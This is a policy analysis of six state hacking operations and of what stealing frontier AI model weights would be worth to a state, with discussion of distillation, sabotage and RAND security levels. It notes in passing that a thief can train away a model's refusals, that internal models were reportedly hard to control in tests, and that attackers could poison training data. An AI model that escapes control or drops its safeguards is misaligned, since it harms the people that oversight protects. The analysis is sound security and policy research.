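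## What the cases show about when states use their best tools

The two tables below answer the questions from the first section for all six cases. The first covers the targets and the ways in.

| Case | Target and prize | Way in | Would a cheaper way have worked? | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Nuclear weapons simulations, probably Iran's; delay | First computer unknown, then weak passwords | The attackers already used a cheap one | None known |
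| Stuxnet | Centrifuges at Natanz; delay | Contractors' computers and USB drives, perhaps an insider | A quieter version came first and may have failed | Four in Windows, one in Siemens software |
| Equation Group | Governments, companies and others in over 30 countries; intelligence | Websites, altered CD-ROMs, USB sticks | Probably, for some victims | At least four |
| FORCEDENTRY | Activists and reportedly diplomats; messages and contacts | Silent iMessage | Doubtful for people who ignored suspicious links | At least one |
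| Triangulation | Kaspersky staff and reportedly diplomats; intelligence | Silent iMessage | Unknown | Four |
| Coruna | Selected phones, then Ukrainians, then cryptocurrency owners; intelligence, later money | Web pages | The attackers already relied on old flaws | Some when written; useless on updated phones by 2025 |

The second covers how far the attackers tailored and restrained each operation, and how it ended.

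| Case | Work for one target | Restraint | Discovery | Tools afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Very large | Spread only on internal networks, avoided 18 security products | Explained in 2026, 21 years after its makers built it | Obsolete, no known reuse |
| Stuxnet | Very large | Sabotaged only matching controllers, had dates to stop spreading | 2010, at least two and a half years after release | Flaws patched, code public |
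| Equation Group | Small for most victims | Validator; best implants for a few | 2015, after more than 13 years | Leaked; states and criminals reused them |
| FORCEDENTRY | Almost none | Little | 2021, after at least seven months | Flaw patched; NSO had another exploit by 2023 |
| Triangulation | Little per phone | Two validators, implant that deleted itself | 2023, after about four years | Zero-days patched, framework developed further |
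| Coruna | None known | Early users chose their victims, criminals did not | 2025, age unknown | Criminals still used it in 2026 |

### Does the value of the target decide the tools?

Attackers put more work into valuable targets. Stuxnet's makers designed their attack for the valves and motors of a single plant, and fast16's makers wrote rules for particular versions of two simulation programs. Both groups apparently aimed to slow a nuclear programme.

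The US seems to have had similar priorities. It carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, nearly three-quarters of them against top-priority targets, according to a secret intelligence budget that Edward Snowden gave to the Washington Post (the Post's article ran in the Daily Herald as *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*). Former officials said these targets included Iran, Russia, China, North Korea and nuclear proliferation.

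The value of the target is a worse guide to which exploits the attackers will use. fast16's target was about as important as Stuxnet's, yet the operation used no known zero-day. NSO's customers used one of the best iPhone exploits in the world against activists. Those activists probably mattered a great deal to the governments that spied on them. But unless someone can measure a target's value separately from the tool used on it, the claim that states use their best exploits on their most valuable targets will fit any case.

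The leaked budget also gives an idea of how the NSA treated ordinary targets. Under a project called GENIE, the agency had active implants on 68,975 machines in 2011 but made full use of only 8,448, about one in eight, because human operators had to control them. It had 1,870 people for this work. Its hacking unit, TAO, kept ready-made software templates for breaking into common brands of routers and firewalls. By the end of 2013, the NSA expected to control at least 85,000 implants on an annual budget of $652 million, or about $7,700 per implant. This average is crude, since an implant can last for years and some must have cost far more than others.

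The NSA also set aside $25.1 million that year to buy software vulnerabilities, equal to only 4 percent of GENIE's budget. At the market prices RAND reports, the money would buy ten of the most expensive zero-days or about 2,500 of the cheapest. Skilled people were scarcer, and the NSA called in its elite operators when it faced its best foreign rivals. A target's value therefore seems to determine how much expert attention it gets more than which exploit the attackers use.

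### Does using a tool destroy it?

Attackers used several of these tools for years. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, and Triangulation ran in some form for about four. Software makers fixed the flaws only after someone discovered the attacks or, in EternalBlue's case, after the NSA itself reported the flaw.

Discovery usually did end the useful life of a flaw, at least against updated devices. The developers' other work lasted longer. Google's list of Coruna's browser exploits gives an unusually clear view of how a supplier replaces what it loses:

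| Exploit | iOS versions it attacked |
|---|---|
| buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 |
| jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 |
| bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 |
| terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 |
| cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 |

Each exploit works from the version where the previous one stopped working. Together, the five cover every main release over about 51 months, an average of roughly ten months each. The list does not give completion dates for the exploits, so customers may have had to wait for some replacements.

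Eleven of Coruna's 23 exploits had no entry in the public catalogue of flaws when Google published its analysis. Google could not name an iOS version that had stopped the five exploits that bypass pointer authentication. The kit also had reusable modules for bypassing other defences. Google warned that groups with copies of the kit could combine its techniques with newly found flaws, so patching the old flaws did not make the techniques useless.

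The makers of fast16 had planned for reuse much earlier. According to SentinelOne, the carrier had slots for several self-spreading components, called "wormlets", and the recovered copy used only one. They could therefore give the carrier a new payload or a new way to spread without changing much of it.

Stuxnet's exposure did not end American operations either. The US carried out 231 in 2011, the year after Stuxnet's discovery, and The Hindu inferred from this that President Obama had not been deterred. But without a count for 2009, nobody can tell whether the programme slowed down.

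All of this affects L, the loss from discovery in the earlier rule. If a team has a replacement ready, L is only the value of that replacement and of the access the team loses while switching. L can be the value of the whole operation when the operation depends on one contractor's laptop or one hidden hardware feature.

### Do states use their best tools only when cheaper ones fail?

In two recent operations, state hackers reached very valuable targets by ordinary means. Russian intelligence broke into the corporate email of Microsoft, a company whose software much of the world's government and business depends on. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes the method:

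1. The attackers tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts. They made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, so the failed logins did not stand out.
2. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.
3. From there, they took over an old test application that had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
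4. They created more applications, along with a new user account to approve them. They then used the old application to give the new ones access to company mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. The attackers had read the email of senior leaders and of staff in the security, legal and other departments. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* (2024) reports that they later accessed source code and internal systems.

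The American and British governments say the group belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft says the group has used advanced techniques against login systems in some highly targeted cases, so it was evidently capable of more than password guessing. Nobody outside the SVR knows whether it had already tried a more advanced technique against Microsoft.

Simple methods work surprisingly well on large organisations because attackers need only one weak account. If one account in 10,000 has a guessable password and no second login check, a company with 20,000 accounts has an 86 percent chance of having at least one. Microsoft says its current policies would have required the second check if its staff had set up the same test system in 2024.

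The second example is a much larger campaign by Salt Typhoon, one of the security industry's names for a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into telephone and internet companies. An FBI official said the group had targeted over 600 companies in more than 80 countries, according to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025). With this access, Chinese intelligence could identify people's communications and follow their movements around the world.

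Agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, described the methods of Chinese state-sponsored hackers in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). The hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws in routers and other network equipment, including a Cisco flaw from 2018. Once inside a router, they could open new ways in, copy the traffic passing through it and use trusted connections between providers to reach other networks. They also broke into devices that were useful only as a route to a target.

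The agencies had not seen the Salt Typhoon hackers use a zero-day. But they called the first point of entry a "critical information gap", so they evidently did not know how the hackers had entered some of the networks. The case is good evidence that old flaws were enough to break into many telecom companies, but weaker evidence that the hackers never needed anything better.

In both operations, the attackers got in by simple means and then needed more skill to move around unnoticed. Similarly, fast16 used weak passwords to deliver very sophisticated sabotage. Attackers can choose a different quality of tool for each stage, so even an expensive operation may not need a costly exploit to get in.

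#### When to start with the cheap method

Under the earlier rule, a state chooses between the cheap tool and the best one, but it can often try the cheap one first. In the invented gas negotiation, the exploit chain had an expected net gain of $48 million, which is $80 million minus $32 million in expected costs. A government that starts with the deceptive email has a 30 percent chance of winning the $100 million prize, and it can still use the chain if the email fails. This plan is worth $30 million + 0.7 × $48 million, or about $64 million, so the government does better by starting with the email, even though the chain is the better choice if it can use only one of them.

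This assumes that a failed email does no harm. If it might make the negotiator suspicious enough to ruin the second attempt, the plan loses value. Once the chance of this exceeds about 46 percent, the government should start with the chain.

Security researchers are likely to investigate a suspicious link, so Triangulation's operators had good reason to start with a silent exploit against Kaspersky. The reason to start with advanced exploits was less clear at Natanz. A clumsy break-in could have led Iran to search the plant, but the attackers began with a version of Stuxnet that used no Windows exploits and added the zero-days later.

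Some cases do not fit the claim that states save their best tools for when simpler ones fail. NSO's customers had no financial reason to try something simpler first. The Equation Group sent altered CD-ROMs with two zero-days to people who had attended a scientific conference, and there is no sign that it had tried simpler methods on them. A state may also prefer an exploit it already owns because it is quicker or harder to notice. The evidence supports the weaker claim that states often use simpler methods when these are good enough, and are most likely to do so when the loss of a better tool would fall on them.

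### How rare are the largest operations?

The 2011 count of 231 offensive operations, often cited as a measure of American hacking, leaves out most of it because the US government classed spying separately, as "exploitation". The government defined an offensive operation as one meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers. Stuxnet and fast16 would fit that definition, while the Equation Group's usual work would be counted among GENIE's tens of thousands of implants.

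Most of the offensive operations were also modest. According to the Daily Herald, they typically slowed a network connection, filled a screen with static or scrambled basic calculations. Experts knew of no other American cyberattack that had done as much physical damage as Stuxnet. So the figure of 231 is evidence of frequent activity, but not of how often the United States used its best tools.

RAND says that even the most advanced states carry out OC5 operations infrequently. It gives no annual number, but budgets limit how many a state can run. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, all of which would pay for fewer than four operations at RAND's OC5 ceiling of $1 billion. North Korea's entire cyber programme allegedly cost between $400 million and $800 million a year. Many OC5 operations presumably cost less than the ceiling or spread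 their costs over several years, but no state could run dozens of billion-dollar operations at once on such budgets.

A shortage of experts may limit states even more than money does. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers have struggled to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale and to predict the effects of those attacks. Sulmeyer thinks AI agents may change this.

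Of the six cases, Stuxnet is the most likely to have reached OC5. Cost estimates for the whole operation range from $300 million to $1 billion, at least 30 times RAND's OC4 ceiling. fast16 may also have reached OC5, given the nuclear expertise and intelligence it required, but there are no cost figures for it. SentinelOne found version-control markings in its code that were typical of Unix systems from the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that experienced engineers from a government or military setting built it. That fits a long-running programme but is little help in estimating what one operation cost.

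Triangulation is harder to classify. Its use of undocumented hardware fits RAND's description of expertise years ahead of public knowledge. But even if the operators had bought all four zero-days for this campaign at RAND's highest price of $2.5 million each, they would have spent $10 million, exactly the OC4 ceiling. The hidden hardware feature could have cost much more to find, or almost nothing if an insider supplied it.

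The Equation Group ran a very large programme, but most of its individual infections were probably far below OC5. An NSO customer's $7 million licence is also below OC5, in the OC4 range. Coruna's later users needed even fewer resources because they had a finished kit.

NSO, the Equation Group and Coruna's developers each reused tools or code for years, and even Stuxnet shared two exploits with the older Fanny worm. Sabotage requires more new work because attackers have to understand the particular machine or calculation they want to disrupt.

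### What the public record leaves out

Every known case was discovered because something went wrong or somebody was looking. Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers. Triangulation's operators kept reinfecting phones at a security company. NSO's customers attacked activists whose phones Citizen Lab examined, and criminals put Coruna on public websites. Researchers found the Equation Group through a computer that several other groups had also infected. An operation that infected three phones for a month and then stopped would have given investigators far fewer chances to find it.

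Suppose a state runs 100 advanced operations. Eighty are small and short, and 20 spread widely or last for years. If investigators discover 5 percent of the small ones and half of the others, the public will learn of 4 small operations and 10 widespread or long ones. Anyone studying those 14 cases would think that most of the state's advanced operations are widespread or long, when only a fifth are.

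Discovery rates are unknown. The national security experts who told RAND that most top-tier attacks had never become public were describing only the ones they knew about. Even official overseers may not know about every operation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Senator Carl Levin complained in 2010 that the Defense Department had carried out several offensive cyber operations without reporting any to the armed services committees. His committee learned of them only because it asked after reading a newspaper article.

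Some conclusions hold even if the record is incomplete. A single case proves that something is possible, so it is certain that attackers can damage machinery behind an air gap, keep using a framework after losing its zero-days, and get into a major technology company with a guessed password. Undiscovered operations could only add to the known capabilities of states, and would also strengthen the finding that advanced tools can survive years of use.

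The known cases are much weaker evidence of what is typical. They do not give a reliable average for how long tools last, because the tools that have lasted longest may still be secret. They also cannot establish q, the added chance of losing a tool by using it, because nobody knows how many uses went unnoticed. RAND warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how common and feasible advanced attacks are.

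Relying on discovered operations most weakens the claim that states prefer cheap methods. If a state routinely used silent exploits on easy targets and erased its traces, investigators would rarely find out. They would be more likely to notice attacks that used guessed passwords or old router flaws, so cheap methods may look more common than they are. The economic argument for trying cheap methods first does not depend on the known cases, but those cases cannot show how often states follow it.

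fast16 is a warning about both kinds of conclusion. Researchers recognised its importance partly because of a leaked NSA file. Without that leak, people might still date the beginning of this kind of sabotage to Stuxnet.

### Judging China and Russia from mostly American cases

Investigators have linked all six cases to the United States, Israel, their allies or their suppliers, though the evidence is much stronger for the Equation Group than for Triangulation. The two operations that began with ordinary methods, the Microsoft and Salt Typhoon intrusions, were Russian and Chinese. This report includes them because they began that way, so they are not evidence that Russia and China usually rely on simpler methods than Western states do.

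The evidence also depends on who finds and publishes it. Kaspersky, a Russian company, found the Equation Group and Triangulation, while American companies and governments have published much of what is known about Chinese and Russian operations. Each has better access to some victims than others, and may have different reasons to publish. Antiy, the Chinese company that accused SentinelOne of psychological warfare over fast16, also has national ties.

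Plenty of evidence shows that China and Russia have advanced capabilities. The 2013 Daily Herald article says that American intelligence regarded them as the most formidable cyber threats, with Iran a distant third, and that American malware worked much like the tools US officials attributed to China. The Chinese-linked group Buckeye added its own zero-day to a copied NSA tool. RAND notes that the FBI's director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, although a large workforce does not prove that it has experts like those who built Stuxnet.

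Recent Chinese operations have also used more than old router flaws. In December 2025, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers were using a backdoor called Brickworm to keep long-term access to government and technology networks, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers used Brickworm malware to breach critical US infrastructure*. China denied the accusations. Because Brickworm is an implant, its discovery shows that the hackers could stay hidden in a network, but not how they got in.

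The suspected Russian group's use of Coruna in Ukraine is even harder to interpret. The group attacked outdated iPhones with exploits that others had written, perhaps because it had nothing better. But a state with excellent exploits of its own would also have reason to use a second-hand kit on such phones, since it would lose little if someone discovered the attack.

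## What frontier model weights would be worth to a state

The attackers in the six cases wanted to break machines, falsify calculations, read messages or steal money. A state that copied the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, would get a tool it could use for many purposes. The copy's value would depend mainly on how far ahead the model was of anything the state could otherwise get, and how long that lead lasted.

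### What a copy would give the thief

A closed model, one whose maker keeps the weights private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The newest models have probably cost more, because the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Figures for single models are hard to compare because companies count different things. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

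A state that stole the weights would avoid most of this spending. It could run the model immediately and fine-tune it, meaning train it further for its own purposes. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights, argues that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost. Copying the file is nearly free, but running a large model still requires expensive chips.

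Anyone can use many frontier models for the price of a subscription, so a stolen copy of a public model is valuable only for what a subscription does not offer. One advantage is that the developer cannot see the questions, so a state could use the model to analyse intercepted messages or look for flaws in another country's software. Another is that the developer cannot cut off access.

A state that stole the weights could also use the model without its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs to detect misuse. Those programs are not part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to use their models safely.

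A state that stole model weights could also keep them indefinitely. Apple stopped the FORCEDENTRY exploit by fixing a flaw, but a developer cannot patch or recall weights that are already in another country's data centre. The state could use the model every day without the risk of losing it that comes with each use of an exploit.

### What else the thief would need

To run the model, a state would mainly need chips. A model with two trillion weights of one byte each would take up two terabytes. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could just hold it, and sixteen would leave room for the calculations. Any serious intelligence agency could afford that for a few hundred analysts, since one set of chips can serve many people at once. But a state that wanted to run thousands of copies day and night would need tens of thousands of chips, and a state under export controls may not have them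 to spare.

The thief must also know the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. Weight files normally record the name and size of each block of numbers, which would give engineers a good start. They might have to guess other details, and a wrong guess can turn the output into nonsense. Stealing the software that runs the model as well would be easier than guessing. Thiergart and colleagues include models, research and software among the assets that AI companies should protect.

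Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe other know-how that makes a finished model cheaper or better to use. Some of it reduces the computing power needed for each answer, and some is in the "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A thief without this know-how might get less work out of the same model.

All this requires skilled staff, though far fewer than it takes to build a frontier model. China has several companies that train and run large models, so it could probably use stolen weights within weeks. North Korea would have more trouble, but it could sell the weights to someone with more chips. A file of weights is as easy to copy as Coruna's exploits, which passed between very different groups.

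### Models that automate AI research

The best argument for a very high value comes from Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. They argue that a company close to fully automating AI research gets more of a model's value from using it for internal research than from customers, because each model helps to build a better one. A state that stole the model would gain part of the ability to build its successors, and a state without such a model could fall far behind its rivals.

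OpenAI says it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only one or two years from building the next generation of AI on its own. Both companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful, but they also see their internal results before anyone else.

People who work on AI security share the concern. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible projects. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The ranking is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but it does not measure what a theft would be worth.

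The argument depends heavily on whether AI research is limited more by researchers or by chips, because a stolen model can do the work of researchers but needs chips to run. A state with a tenth of the developer's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model and a tenth as many experiments. It would make faster progress than it could without the model, but it would fall behind the developer again even if it began with the same model. If most advances need very large experiments, a state short of chips would gain much less.

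### Stronger models inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the most valuable weights belong to models that no customer can use. A state can rent a public model or copy some of its skills from its answers, but to get an internal model's capabilities it would have to steal the weights, recruit somebody with access or build an equally good model.

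Axios also reported that the companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. That should make a cautious government less eager to run a stolen one, since the government would face the same problem with fewer people who understood the model. A government that feared falling behind might run it anyway.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement was the clearest public sign of what an internal model might be worth to an intelligence agency.

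The companies did not name any algorithms. They are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings and have tightened security around their most capable models. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

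Three days earlier, the NSA had urged organisations to speed up the same move, citing private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that American agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot tell how practical an attack would be, but the companies would hardly bring forward an expensive change by several years over something they considered harmless.

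AI had already begun to produce more serious results in this field that year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

A spy agency would highly value a secret weakness in cryptography now in use. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Changing the encryption standards protects new messages but not copies an adversary has already stored.

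It is less clear that the state would need the weights for this. A description of the weaknesses might fill only a few pages, and a state that stole it would not have to find them again. The model, however, might find other weaknesses, including ones its makers have not looked for. Two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that models of this standard can do such work when experts guide them, and that a rival's own models may soon do the same. The companies cite a similar point by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making such discoveries.

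A model that is good at finding software flaws could also help a state replace a lost exploit within days. The state could then risk good exploits on less important targets.

### How quickly the value fades

Weights lose value as better models appear. Across language models released from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a model that cost $500 million in computing to train could be matched for about $62 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. The current rate may be different.

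A stolen model is useful to a state only while it is better than the open-weight models anyone can download and the models the state can build itself, and both keep improving. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months.

A simple calculation shows how much timing matters. Let T be the stolen model's lead, in months, over the best alternative, and let D be the number of months the state needs to steal it and get it running. If the alternatives improve steadily and the benefit in each month is proportional to the remaining lead, the total benefit is proportional to

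(T − D)²

With a lead of eight months and a delay of four, the state gets only a quarter of what immediate access would have given it. With a lead of sixteen months and the same delay, the benefit is nine times as large as with the eight-month lead. These numbers are invented, but they show why an internal model could be worth many times more than a public one that is only somewhat weaker. They also show why a state would rather have continuing access to a laboratory, with a copy of each new model, than commit a single theft.

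If the state used the stolen model to find a weakness in a cipher, map a rival's networks or improve its own next model, it would keep those results even after models of similar ability had become common. The value of the theft would therefore last longer if the state used the model mainly for such discoveries rather than for everyday work.

### Distillation as a cheaper route

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the second model's abilities without needing its weights. It is a normal technique when a company uses its own models. To distil a competitor's model, a company sends it huge numbers of questions, often through fraudulent accounts, saves the answers and trains its own model on them.

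In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they had done this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

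The companies reportedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from, and software that switched to another route when an American company blocked one. Moonshot AI allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

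The agencies write that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and lets them develop models much faster and more cheaply. Ten billion tokens at an assumed price of $20 per million would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. A company would still have to pay for its own base model and the training.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 was already public in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or mixed up their dates.

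This does not undermine the broader accusation, which has several sources. The legal and policy site Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee in February 2026, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American companies have a commercial interest in these complaints. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander".

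If a state's companies can use distillation to copy 80 percent of a public model's usefulness, stealing the weights would gain the state only the remaining 20 percent, plus whatever value it places on using the model secretly and without safeguards.

Distillation has limits, however. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood described the models it produces as "near-frontier", so they may remain slightly behind the most advanced ones. Developers can also hinder it, and the American agencies recommend that they look for unusual patterns of use and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out the harder problem that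 blocking accounts does not stop a company from buying other customers' conversations with a model.

For a state, the most important limit on distillation is that nobody outside the company can send questions to an internal model. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the value of stealing a public model's weights but hardly affects the value of stealing an unreleased model's.

### Is the know-how worth more than the weights?

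Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic insights are more strategically valuable than any single model. They use the term for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way of cleaning training data or a better training method. An insight can improve every model a thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights give the thief only one model.

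Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. A company that had stolen the idea before its publication would not have gained a new model but could have made each of its later models much more useful.

Insights may be especially attractive to a state with few chips. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. A state whose methods were a year behind could therefore gain about as much for training by stealing the missing ones as by tripling its supply of chips. Insights are also harder to protect, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough for someone to reveal in casual conversation.

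A stolen research insight takes more work to use than a stolen model, because the thief needs the data, chips and engineers to train a model with it. Some insights also become obsolete or public within weeks, while others stay useful for years. A state with a weak AI industry would usually gain more from the weights, while one with a strong industry might gain more from the insights.

The difference between a developer's model weights and its research insights would shrink if models could automate AI research, because the weights would then contain some of the ability to produce new insights. Even now, engineers can learn some of a developer's methods by studying its weights. A state that had got into a laboratory would have good reason to take both the weights and the research.

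### Sabotage instead of theft

A state that cannot catch up may care more about slowing its rival. Thiergart and colleagues say states have strong incentives to acquire models that automate research "or prevent rivals from doing so", and they warn that attackers could poison the data that goes into a model. fast16 is a precedent for secretly falsifying computations.

A country with few chips might gain little from a stolen model but a lot from a rival's failed training run. Sabotage also avoids having to control a dangerous model. But it gives the attacker no new abilities, and it may have to continue for years because each new model gives the rival another chance to succeed. Developers are less likely to notice theft because it doesn't disrupt their work.

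A state need not choose in advance between copying a model's weights and sabotaging the model. Access that lets it copy the weights might also let it alter them or the training data later. The possibility of sabotage therefore makes access to a laboratory more valuable, even if it makes the weights less important to some states.

### Weights compared with a plant, a phone and a stream of intelligence

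| Target | What the attacker gains | How long the gain lasts | What the victim can do after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant (Stuxnet) | Delay to a weapons programme | Under three months to two years, by different estimates | Replace the machines and remove the malware |
| A person's phone (FORCEDENTRY) | Messages, contacts and location | While the phone stays infected, though stolen messages remain | Install the patch |
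| Many foreign networks (Equation Group) | A stream of intelligence | Years, if nobody notices | Remove the implants |
| Frontier model weights | A tool for many tasks | Probably months for everyday use, longer for discoveries | Cannot recall the copy |

Training a frontier model costs about as much as Stuxnet did by the higher estimates. A state with the chips and skills would therefore do better to train its own model than to spend that much stealing one, unless it was in a hurry. Theft makes more sense for a state that cannot buy the chips or believes a year's delay would be disastrous.

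Training cost is therefore a poor measure of what weights are worth. Slayton's estimate implies that Stuxnet's makers valued their goal at about a hundred times what they spent. A government might place a similarly high value on a model's weights if it believed the model could determine who leads in AI, but it would not if it saw the model as a better office assistant.

A state that stole the weights would also learn little from them about a rival's intentions. Hacking a minister's phone can reveal a negotiating position that no AI model contains. For ordinary spying, stolen weights are more like a large team of analysts than a new source, so they are most useful to an agency that already collects more than its staff can read.

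The weights of a model the public can already use are probably not as high a priority for a state as Natanz was, because subscriptions, open-weight models and distillation provide much of the same value. The weights of an internal model that could automate research or break working cryptography would plausibly rank that high.

### The record of attempts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by a state or anyone else as of December 2025, and none has come to light since. The report mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including the Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email.

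*Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (SecurityBrief UK, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Google had seen more distillation attempts but no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups of the kind states run. The American agencies' September advisory is also about distillation. In December, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic poorly protected against state hackers, but Faisal's account of the reviews mentions no theft.

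The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no one has stolen frontier model weights. Stuxnet broke centrifuges and Triangulation made phones behave strangely, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. If a state ran the copy only on its own secret networks, outsiders would have little to notice.

The distillation campaigns may be slight evidence against a theft, because companies with the weights of the newest American models would have less reason to send those models millions of questions through resellers. But a spy agency that had stolen such weights might not share them with commercial firms, since a leak or a suspiciously similar product could reveal the theft.

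## Whether stealing model weights would take a state's best tools

A state would need its best tools to steal a frontier model's weights only if the model's owner could stop less advanced attacks. At the end of 2026, the leading AI companies probably could not. They built their defences mainly against criminals, and Anthropic says that its own do not cover state attackers who use new chains of zero-days.

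### The five security levels

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise RAND's five levels:

| Level | What the defences should stop | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | OC1 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | OC2 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | OC3 |
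| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | OC5 |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels, whose defences "can likely" stop their attackers. One could only "plausibly" claim that SL5 defences stop most of theirs. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

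By these definitions, an OC4 operation should often succeed against a company at SL3. It might use one or two zero-days, but it would not need a thousand people or a state's rarest techniques.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed both companies at or just below SL3. Faisal writes that the newspaper got the rating from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

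Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders cannot give companies credit for the controls they keep secret. Outsiders can also miss weaknesses, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but does not show that it was too harsh.

Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 is better evidence than the disputed rating, because companies rarely understate their own security in public. A security blog's commentary on the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes its appendix on weight security. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic says they do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel zero-day chains, and that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.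 The exclusion of insiders may explain why a reviewer would put Anthropic just below SL3, since SL3 defences should stop them.

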